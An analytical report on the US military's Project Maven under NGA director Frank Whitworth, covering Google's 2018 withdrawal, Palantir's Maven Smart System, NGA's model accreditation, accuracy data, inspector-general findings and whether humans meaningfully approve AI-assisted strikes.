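# Project Maven under Frank Whitworth's NGA: reception and criticism

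## Google's 2018 withdrawal and Maven's move to the NGA

Project Maven is a United States military program that applies machine learning to intelligence, especially to drone and satellite imagery. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set it up in April 2017 with a team of six. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it as the Pentagon's first attempt to deploy deep learning in a combat theater. Maven became famous in 2018, when Google employees discovered that their company was helping to build it. In 2023 most of the program moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and makes maps for the armed forces and the intelligence services. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directed the agency from June 2022 to November 2025, as Maven spread through the US military.

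### From drone video to a commander's map

Maven began because drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the program day to day until late 2021, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, an account of a July 2017 conference. People first mark and label the objects in stored images. A computer vision model is a program that learns from these labelled images to find and classify objects in new ones. Maven's first models covered 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against Islamic State.

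A detection is any object that a model marks, correctly or not. The early models assessed each frame of video separately, so a box around a vehicle could appear, vanish and reappear within a second. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, said that analysts in Somalia, where the team first tried the models, soon stopped using them because the flickering was so distracting. The models improved, and retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, said in DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven's future management* (2022) that they could tell an adult from a child and track an adult carrying a weapon.

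A detection becomes useful to a commander once software has worked out where the object is on the ground. The detection and its coordinates then go to a display. The main display is the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data company Palantir that shows Maven's detections and other battlefield data on one map. In the version used in 2024, yellow boxes marked potential targets, and blue boxes marked friendly forces or places on the no-strike list. An operator could approve or reject a potential target, rank it against others and send it directly to a weapon system.

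Those actions are part of the targeting cycle, the steps of finding a possible target, checking and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result. Detection comes at the start. A correct detection of a truck does not show whose truck it is, who is inside, or whether an attack would be lawful.

Officials usually describe Maven as keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. The Maven Smart System is also a decision support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Both descriptions can apply even when that person accepts the system's recommendations without checking them enough, a tendency called automation bias.

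### What Google supplied and what its staff feared

Cukor wanted to work with Google from the start. He tried its research units DeepMind and Google Brain without success, then turned to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers and signed a contract in September 2017. Manson says in Hendrix's interview that Cukor hoped Google would provide computer vision algorithms to identify objects in drone video and a map display, "a kind of Google Earth for war", on which the military could plot what the algorithms found.

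Google described a smaller job in public. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) broke the story on 6 March 2018, a week after word of the contract had spread on an internal mailing list. A company spokesperson said the work was "for non-offensive uses only" (Fortune, 2018) and that the Pentagon was using TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning software. The spokesperson conceded that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns".

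*Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reports that by 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter's full text appears in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, had already assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the technology for those purposes once it had it. They also feared for Google's reputation and its ability to hire, and they rejected the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part. They demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy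 never to build "warfare technology".

That week, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained the basis for the fear. Systems of this kind would flag people or objects for human review, and in some cases a missile strike on them would follow. This objection applies even without an autonomous weapon. Greene's assurance could be literally true, with a person approving every strike, and Google's software would still help determine which people came up for review.

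Cukor made the Pentagon's case at the July 2017 conference, saying that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. But he also spoke there of people and computers together improving "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Some of that account rests on Cukor's own recollection, and founders tend to overstate their foresight, but his 2017 remark about weapon systems is consistent with it. The employees seem to have been closer to the truth about the program's purpose than their company's spokesperson.

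Greene told cloud staff on 1 June 2018 that Google would let the 18-month contract lapse in March 2019. By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen people had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later Google published AI principles. It pledged not to build weapons, anything else with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or directly helping others to injure them, or surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. Google would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

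The wording of the principles was less restrictive than the signatories had asked for. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to cancel the existing contract and promised to complete it in a way "consistent with our AI principles". If Google could finish Maven under the principles, they did not plainly forbid it. The principal purpose of a program that finds objects for analysts can be something other than injury, even when some of those objects are later bombed.

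### Who replaced Google, and whether the protest failed

Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that the Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google's departure therefore did not remove the algorithms it had already delivered, much as the 2018 letter had warned, and losing the people who maintained them did more damage.

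Palantir gained the most. Cukor had known the company since 2009 and had used its software in Afghanistan. After the Google protests, he flew out to persuade it to build the map display. Palantir was reluctant at first because it also wanted to do the data analysis. Over about six months, it developed a pilot in competition with other firms, and this pilot became the Maven Smart System. Critics inside the Pentagon accused Cukor of favoring Palantir. He disputes this, and Manson told Hendrix that, as far as she understood, nobody had upheld a complaint. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting.

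According to Manson, Palantir was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract. In May 2024 the department signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million for the Maven platform, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*.

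Maven also became harder for outsiders to examine. Kraus notes that the program has a classified budget and has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google controversy. The timing suggests a reaction to the publicity but does not prove one. Outsiders who want to judge the later Maven have had to rely on officials' speeches, leaks and reporters such as Manson.

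The signatories made two demands of Google. They got the end of its part in Maven, about eleven months after they had asked for it, and a weaker policy than the one they wanted. The protest can still be read as a failure because the military went on to use Maven for targeting, first by passing locations of Russian forces to Ukraine in 2022 and then in its own operations. But a few thousand Google staff had no means of closing a Pentagon program. Manson, who otherwise keeps her distance from both camps, told Hendrix that the campaigners' worries about where the program was heading were "well-founded". One former Maven team member has blamed Google's resistance for a deadly mistaken strike in Kabul, a claim that assumes the withdrawal slowed Maven down.

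The protest can also be read as setting a limit on what a large technology company would do for the military, but that limit applied only to Google and lasted less than seven years. While it was in force, Google kept its military customers, and in December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it deleted its voluntary exclusions for weapons and surveillance, citing global competition for leadership in AI. The events of 2018 had more lasting effects on Maven itself, in the choice of Palantir and the secrecy around the program.

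### Google's return and the Anthropic dispute

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the limits are advisory. The models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for weapons that pick their own targets, without appropriate human oversight, which the contract does not define. The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings, and Google cannot see what users do on a network cut off from the internet. In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI reads the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block any lawful use the government wants.

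More than 580 employees had written to Pichai the day before, urging him to refuse all classified work. They argued that only refusal could guarantee that the company's models played no part in such harms. Quartz (2026) reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its existing defense contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees. Google replied that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and publicly called its terms "shameful". Signatures later reached about a thousand, by one researcher's estimate, but the company did not give way. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told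 *Fortune* that management had learned from 2018 and had closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff once used to organize. Layoffs across the industry had weakened staff further.

Google has kept some of its earlier limits on military work. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms. Google cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that records reviewed by Bloomberg point to an internal ethics review. Google will apparently sell the Pentagon a general-purpose model that could assist with targeting, but will not build a product used only to command armed drones. The 2018 protesters rejected much the same distinction when Greene offered it.

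Anthropic instead sought contract terms that barred mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its model Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Manson's reporting. The Pentagon broke with the company in February 2026 and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court, according to Nolan's article. Google could leave Maven in 2018 and keep bidding for Pentagon business, but a supplier that seeks limits now has reason to expect a penalty. Several competitors have already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

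### The transfer to NGA

The Pentagon announced Maven's move in the spring of 2022. Vice Admiral Robert Sharp, Whitworth's predecessor, said that NGA would take over the labelled data, the algorithms, the testing and "the platform", as Breaking Defense reported. That sounded like nearly everything. But Maven had grown beyond imagery into captured documents and publicly available information, and Federal News Network found it unclear at the time who would inherit that work. By September officials were describing a division. NGA would get the geospatial work, and the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would continue the rest until other organizations could take it on. (The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.)

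NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* dates the handover to January 2023. Whitworth, who by Kraus's account had arrived as a pointed skeptic of Maven, said that May that he had inherited "the geospatial portion of the program", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate 'Maven' AI capabilities into workflows*. Five of Maven's eight initiatives went to NGA, including the analysis of drone video and satellite images, while CDAO kept the text work and the licenses for Palantir's platform. The division was never complete. In May 2025 NGA signed its own platform license contract with Palantir, listed in NGA's *Contract Announcements*, and until 2026 it also handled system administration for the Maven Smart System. NGA under Whitworth was therefore responsible for the models, their detections and part of the platform's upkeep, while military commanders decided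 whether to strike.

A "program of record" is a Pentagon program with its own continuing line in the budget, but the term causes confusion because officials have applied it to two different parts of Maven. NGA Maven, the part that Whitworth's agency took over, became a program of record on 7 November 2023, after nine months of paperwork, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*. On 9 March 2026, after Whitworth had left, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo directing that Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System, also become one, with a target of September 2026. The memo also moved the platform's administration from NGA to CDAO. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the armed services had lacked formal training on the platform because it was not a program of record,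 but that its loose structure had helped it grow so fast. Manson thought the memo changed nothing on paper for NGA Maven, though she intended to check.

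## Whitworth's assurances and how NGA vetted the models

### From critic to owner

Before Whitworth ran the agency that took over Maven, he was one of the program's critics inside the Pentagon. He was then the Joint Staff's intelligence chief and had spent much of his career in targeting. Manson describes, in a book excerpt WIRED published in March 2026, how he pressed Cukor on skipped steps in the targeting cycle, on record-keeping and on cost. Whitworth also wanted to know what Congress would ask "after the bad drop", meaning a bomb that hit the wrong target.

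Anyone investigating a mistaken strike has to reconstruct who identified the target, what they saw and who approved it. If nobody recorded which model made a detection, the investigator cannot tell whether the person or the software failed.

Within a few years of arriving at NGA, Whitworth was, in Kraus's words, "fully sold on the project". In public, he said the reason was the volume of data. In December 2023 he told the Washington AI Network (2023), a discussion forum, that satellite data had grown substantially over 15 years but the number of people assigned to examine it had not. NGA had about 14,500 people, and he did not expect to get more. Cukor told Manson that the budget that came with Maven may have helped win Whitworth over. Both explanations could be true, and no public evidence settles the matter.

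### What Whitworth promised

Some of Whitworth's assurances were narrower than they sound. He told the 2023 audience that "a human will be on this loop". He said that removing the person would take a conscious decision at the highest levels, and that he had received no such guidance. He was describing his current orders and did not promise that they would last. He probably meant little by saying "on" rather than "in", because he used the two phrases almost interchangeably. A human "on the loop" usually supervises a system and can step in, which is a weaker safeguard than a human "in the loop", who must approve each action.

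Whitworth was firmer in late 2024, in a conversation the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Transforming Terrain*. He said that a commander remained accountable and that Maven was an aid to decisions, "not a decision-maker". He said he did not know whether targeting would eventually become autonomous. He thought autonomy was not the American way in offensive operations but probably was in defensive ones, and he deferred to his superiors. There is a separate dispute over how much the person really decides at Maven's speed.

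Whitworth's statements on corroboration are harder to reconcile. Positive identification is the judgment that an object is what the attacker believes it to be, and in particular that it is not civilian. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, he said that "you're always looking for some corroboration", such as another kind of intelligence, before making that judgment. Yet in 2023 he had said that the visual layer alone is sometimes "positive enough for fires", meaning enough to justify dropping a bomb. The two statements are consistent if analysts usually seek corroboration but are not required to have it. When they rely on imagery alone, no second source can catch a mistake in it, so avoiding errors depends heavily on the analyst and the model.

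Whitworth also argued that AI could itself be a guardrail. A machine does not get tired, so it can check the work of an analyst who has been working for 18 hours. This argument is reasonable for things an exhausted person overlooks. It is weaker for the machine's own errors, because automation bias leads people to trust its output too readily, and a tired analyst is also less likely to challenge a high-confidence detection.

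Whitworth said everyone who touched the code would take GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) Responsible AI Training, or GREAT. The course covers the law of armed conflict's principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, and ends with a pledge to uphold them. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that NGA's responsibility for the models was "to set standards and enforce them".

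### Who labels the images

In 2023 Whitworth said that "the buck stops with us" on training the machine, and that this required the best people in the business. He meant NGA's analysts, some with more than 40 years' experience, who know what normal activity looks like in a given place and can spot a change.

NGA's analysts already write "structured observations" of what they see, which are different from the labels a model can learn from. In August 2024, Whitworth said that his workforce would "have a problem" if he told them to spend 15 percent of the day labelling, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’*. A few months later, he explained that they would ask which of their other tasks to drop, and that many of those tasks concerned warning of attack.

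NGA planned to buy data labelling through Sequoia, a request for bids worth more than $700 million. Whitworth called it the largest request for data labelling the Defense Department had ever put out. In November 2025, the month he left, the agency awarded a contract to Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company. Whitworth hoped that labelling would one day become part of an analyst's ordinary work, but he would not say when.

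Contractors can label well, and NGA can check their work, but this is quite different from the veteran analyst teaching the machine. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. If a labeller repeatedly mistakes one kind of truck for another, the model will learn the same mistake.

### What accreditation tests

Model accreditation is NGA's formal finding that an AI model is fit for a stated use. Whitworth announced a pilot in August 2024 under the name Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM, and described its four levels to the Council on Foreign Relations:

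| Level | What the assessors examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation, the certification of the people involved, and the training regimen |
| 2 | The data used to build the model |
| 3 | The model's outputs compared with its inputs |
| 4 | Not described; Whitworth did not expect to reach it "for a while" |

He based the levels on collateral damage estimation, the military's procedure for predicting civilian harm from a strike. In that procedure, planners move to a more demanding level when a strike fails the easier one, whereas under AGAIM a model has to pass each level before moving to the next. On this description, level 3 is the first at which assessors look closely at what a model gets right and wrong. A model could pass level 1 on good paperwork and properly trained staff.

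Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA had also set criteria for its own model card. In these cards, which are common in the AI industry, developers record a model's purpose, training data and test performance so that later users can see where it is likely to fail. Such a card partly answers the question Whitworth once put to Cukor, because after a mistaken strike an investigator could check whether someone had used a model on terrain or objects it had not been assessed on.

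In the same May 2025 speech, Whitworth announced that NGA had accredited its first two models. NGA Maven used one, and another intelligence organization had developed the other. He did not say which level either had reached. NGA has not published the total number of models in Maven, though Whitworth said in August 2024 that it was "way up".

Accreditation was also slow compared with the rate at which the military could produce new models. In the speech that announced the first two accreditations, Whitworth praised GAMBLER, a tool that lets troops in the field create a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. The pilot had taken about nine months to accredit those two models. Whitworth was aware of the tension and promised to keep accreditation quick so that it would not become another burdensome approval. But he also called it an "open invitation" and encouraged developers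 to apply. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations that accreditation was meant to let people who want to use a model know what scrutiny it has been through. That would help a commander choose a model, but nothing in his account would stop the commander from using one that NGA had never examined.

Meanwhile NGA had begun to produce intelligence reports that, as Whitworth put it, "no human hands" had touched. In September 2025 he said that by June 2026 Maven would be sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with the help of large language models. NGA presented its accreditation pilot as a standard for computer vision models, so a model that writes reports would seem to fall outside it. Whitworth's promise about decisions still holds, because a commander reads the report and decides what to do. The plan is harder to reconcile with his assurance in 2023, when he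 warned that large models can hallucinate and said that people would always be needed to compare notes with them. If nobody takes part in writing a report, that comparison has to happen after it reaches the commander, who may have less time and less expertise than an NGA analyst.

### How many people use Maven, and what they think of it

Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reported that Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users. The number had more than quadrupled since March 2024, and it was close to 25,000 later in 2025. The steepest growth came after he left. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quoted figures from the senior Pentagon official James Mazol, who said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System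 account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps then widened its licensing from 1 October.

These numbers count different things, so they cannot be read as one series. Whitworth counted people who received NGA Maven's output through more than 35 military tools, while Mazol was talking about Palantir's platform. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of use. In August 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 accounts on the Maven Smart System, but only about 2,500 of the account holders logged in at least a few times a week.

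Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco says in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* that the platform is growing "because people like it". They may like it for reasons that have little to do with computer vision. Rear Admiral Liam Hulin of Central Command praised the platform for bringing 179 live data feeds into one place. Staff had previously read figures off one screen and typed them into another, which left plenty of room for error. Whitworth said in 2023 that the commands were excited about the interface. A commander could value all of this even if the detections were mediocre, so the growth in users is weak evidence that NGA's models are accurate.

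Some assessments were less favorable. Brigadier General Cogbill gave Maven a "C+". James Rizzo, another user, put the number of detections at 850 million. If NGA's 14,500 people had to check them all, each would have nearly 60,000 to review. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, raised the problem of bandwidth, which matters because Maven relies on images and video. Whitworth compared NGA's daily experience to a phone struggling to send a high-resolution picture. In August 2024, he warned that Maven was slowing down because it was running many more models and detections on the computing power it had in 2017.

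### How accurate the models are

NGA lists several "key objectives" that Maven has "aided", including making its models accurate enough to "meet or exceed" people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This could mean that the models now match people, as most readers would assume, or only that Maven has made progress toward that goal. NGA does not say which models it tested, on what objects, or against which people.

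The best-known accuracy figures count against Whitworth's assurances. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall to 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data was heavily weighted toward deserts. Manson's book, published two years later, describes a similar drop at an earlier stage of the program, when models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets.

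A model can fail to mark a tank that is there (a miss) or mark something else as a tank (a false alarm), and a success rate may not distinguish between these errors. Making the model more cautious usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. Bloomberg's percentages do not separate Maven's misses from its false alarms. Kraus's remark that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong concerns false alarms, which matter more as the volume of detections grows. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA received millions of detections a day. If 99 percent of one million detections were correct, analysts would still face 10,000 false ones a day.

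A model can be useful even if it is worse than a soldier on any given picture. Robert Work recalled that before Maven, analysts could get through only about 15 percent of the drone video. If we assume, crudely, that tanks were spread evenly through the footage and that Bloomberg's rates applied to it, people working alone would find 84 percent of the tanks in that 15 percent, or about 13 percent of all the tanks. A model that processed all the video would find 60 percent. That is a good argument for using Maven to decide where people should look, but it doesn't show that the model can be trusted to identify what is there, which is what matters for positive identification.

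NGA's web page mentions news from May 2025, so the agency was still publishing its claim more than a year after Bloomberg's report. The models may well have improved in between, but neither NGA nor Whitworth has attached a newer percentage to the claim. In 2025 Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and that the best way to measure a year's progress was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. The figure he then gave was for speed, an 80 percent drop in the models' delay in producing detections in the year after NGA Maven became a program of record. A faster model helps the analysts who use it, but its speed doesn't measure how often it confuses a civilian truck with a military one.

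The gap may not be unique to NGA. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Defense Department as a whole lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and does not appear to be developing them. Kuntz was not answering Whitworth, but such tools would need to predict failures like the drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines, which an accreditation based on one type of terrain would not reveal.

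### What the auditors found

The first outside check came in January 2022, five months before Whitworth arrived at NGA. Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the Maven team had monitored its contracts properly, with daily contact and weekly meetings, but had never written down its procedures. The inspector general warned that oversight could lapse as staff changed and the program grew. Whitworth had questioned Cukor about record-keeping along similar lines.

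A second review covered Whitworth's own tenure. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA opened a joint evaluation of how the agency was integrating Maven. The Pentagon's office told DefenseScoop that it had started the evaluation on its own initiative (*Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*). The final report, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), is dated 10 February 2026, three months after Whitworth left. (Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) The report is classified, no redacted version exists, and its one recommendation is listed as open.

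The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a short public summary of the evaluation. The evaluators credited NGA with "significant progress" in building Maven into its own work and supplying it to the military, in line with Pentagon policy. They also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritizing, standardizing, or sustaining Maven's AI capabilities. Although they described this as outside the scope of their review, they recommended that NGA write down a process for fielding Maven's AI, with milestones, a maintenance plan, and a way to collect and rank users' requests.

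Four years after the first review, with the program under new management, auditors again found that Maven worked but that its managers had not documented how they ran it. Whitworth had introduced real standards for individual models and the people who build them, but for the program as a whole he left unfinished something close to what he had once demanded of Cukor. The summary does not indicate that the evaluators tested whether Maven's detections were correct, and doing so was not part of their stated objective. On 29 June 2026 the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) began checking the status of this recommendation and several others.

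### NGA's standards after the 2026 transfer

Feinberg's March 2026 memo, issued a month after the joint evaluation, took day-to-day administration of the Maven Smart System away from NGA. According to DefenseScoop, it also transferred NGA's oversight of the platform to CDAO and its role as authorizing official to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The authorizing official accepts the security risk of running a system on government networks and can refuse permission for it to operate.

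NGA keeps its computer vision models, and its director remains the functional manager for geospatial intelligence, the role on which Whitworth based his claim to set standards for anything in the "visual domain". The accreditation scheme should therefore survive. But it is voluntary, and the strongest reason to seek accreditation would be that the main platform, the Maven Smart System, required it. NGA no longer runs that system. CDAO could require every vision model on it to have an NGA card and reach a given level, but none of the memo's reported terms oblige CDAO to do so.

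Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. A former senior defense official doubted the testing would be rigorous, telling DefenseScoop that such a hurried transfer probably left security flaws. Putting one office in charge of the platform could make accountability clearer, since Congress would know whom to ask about it. But after a bad strike, investigators would still have to deal with both NGA, for the model that made the detection, and CDAO, for the software that showed it to a commander.

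## Whether a person controls the targeting

Few critics dispute Whitworth's literal claim that a person makes the decision. Kraus accepts that the Maven Smart System keeps a human in the loop, but notes that its detections let people play a smaller role in targeting. Critics question how small that role has become, and whether the person approving a strike has the time and information to refuse it.

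### From a detection to a strike

The Pentagon has demonstrated the platform in public, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps from detection to strike. A computer vision model puts a yellow box around an object, and an analyst reviews the label. A user then selects the object as a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, with details such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

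People therefore decide at least three things: whether the label is right, whether the object is a proper target, and whether a particular weapon should hit it. More people may take part than the demonstrations show. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform. In those exercises, soldiers narrowed possible targets to lawful ones in a separate step, and strike requests went up the chain of command for approval.

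The analyst sees the picture inside the box and can compare it with other feeds. According to CSIS, the interface also includes information about friendly forces and civilians in the area. But a computer vision model's output doesn't explain why it drew a box, so the analyst can check the box only by looking at the picture again or finding other evidence. A commander who later approves the request may be relying on both the analyst's judgment and the model's output.

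CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. CSIS does not compare the quality of decisions made with and without Maven.

### "Points of interest" for Ukraine

Maven's first big test began before Whitworth reached NGA, while the program still belonged to the Pentagon's team. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing what it called "points of interest" to the Ukrainian military. It used the phrase to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The packages often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps passed 70 of them with Maven's help, and on its record day it passed 267, according to Kraus.

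Under this arrangement, Americans chose what to pass on and Ukrainians chose whether to fire. The Americans could see the imagery and the detection, but officially they were not approving a strike. The Ukrainians were approving one, but if they received only what Kraus lists, they could not check the detection without a drone or an observer of their own. Some locations were off by as much as 50 meters, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas program that summarized Manson's book.

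In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that sometimes only seconds passed between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting to send a weapon to it. That leaves little time for a second, independent check. But even 267 points in a day is about one every five minutes, and a team of analysts could examine each one properly at that rate before passing it on. The Americans also retrained the algorithms on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and a column of tanks is easier to identify than a lone truck.

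### The strikes of February 2024

By February 2024, NGA had been responsible for Maven's computer vision models for a year. On 2 February, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria, five days after an attack in Jordan killed three US service members. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms helped narrow down the targets. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* called Moore's comments the strongest confirmation yet that the military was using the technology to find targets that it then struck.

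Like Whitworth, Moore said that Maven helped to find potential targets, and that people verified them and decided whether to use weapons. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said. She also gave an example of people rejecting the software's advice. In exercises in late 2023, Central Command tried an AI system that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, and it "frequently fell short" of human planners. Staff who compare a tool with their own work and find it worse are not approving whatever it produces. They also had up to five days to prepare the February strikes, so they may have had time to check carefully.

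Moore's remark that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off" is weaker evidence, because staff know only about the errors they noticed. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reported that Iraq's government said the strikes had hit its security forces and civilian sites. That doesn't establish an error by Maven, since planners could have chosen those sites for other reasons. To find out, an investigator would need to know which targets had started as Maven detections. Central Command later said it "did not know" when asked about AI in those strikes, according to The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026). If the command has no record of which targets came from Maven, outsiders cannot test Moore's assurance, and perhaps nobody inside the command can either.

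### How much time an approver has

An unnamed NGA official said that the military's capacity had risen from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000. CSIS, citing Manson's book, attributes the tenfold gain to computer vision and the further fivefold gain to large language models. Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by the number of targets gives the average time available for each:

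| Targets in a day | One person approving | 25 people approving at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 267 (record for Ukraine) | 5 minutes 24 seconds | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 1,000 (roughly the first day of the Iran war) | 86 seconds | 36 minutes |
| 5,000 (claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 7 minutes |

The staffing figure is an assumption, because the military has not published how many people approve targets. The 5,000 is also a capacity, not a count of approvals. The real numbers are lower, though still large. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began three months after Whitworth left NGA, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Manson put the total after ten days at about 6,000, or roughly 550 a day after the first day.

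The averages in the table also greatly overstate how much time the approver gets for the hardest cases, which are moving or newly found targets. Manson expected many of the targets in Iran to be of this kind. A missile launcher on the move may be in view for only minutes. Planners can study a fixed bunker for weeks before a war, so they may have approved many of the first day's targets well in advance.

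Probasco's paper reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped the platform would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. At that rate, if all 20 people did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

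Supporters of Maven reply that most of the old process was clerical. Cukor said in March 2026 that before these tools, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Software that gathers the data could give people more time to check targets and still make the whole process faster. Probasco also describes the slower manual process as full of opportunities for error.

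This is a good reply, but it depends on what commanders do with the time they save. If Cukor's percentages applied to the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people would have done as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20, freed from all data gathering, would do a third as much. The comparison is crude, because Cukor was giving a rough impression and not describing that cell, but it shows that cutting staff by 99 percent can more than cancel out the time the software saves. Commanders can also use the time to strike more targets. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Neither example suggests that most of the saved time went into checking.

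### What an approval is worth

Manson told Bateman that it is "not sufficient" to promise that a human will always make the decision. She wants to know when the algorithms are reliable, when commanders have chosen not to rely on them, and whether people under pressure would second-guess the machine or themselves. She was speaking about military AI in general, but Whitworth gave much the same assurance.

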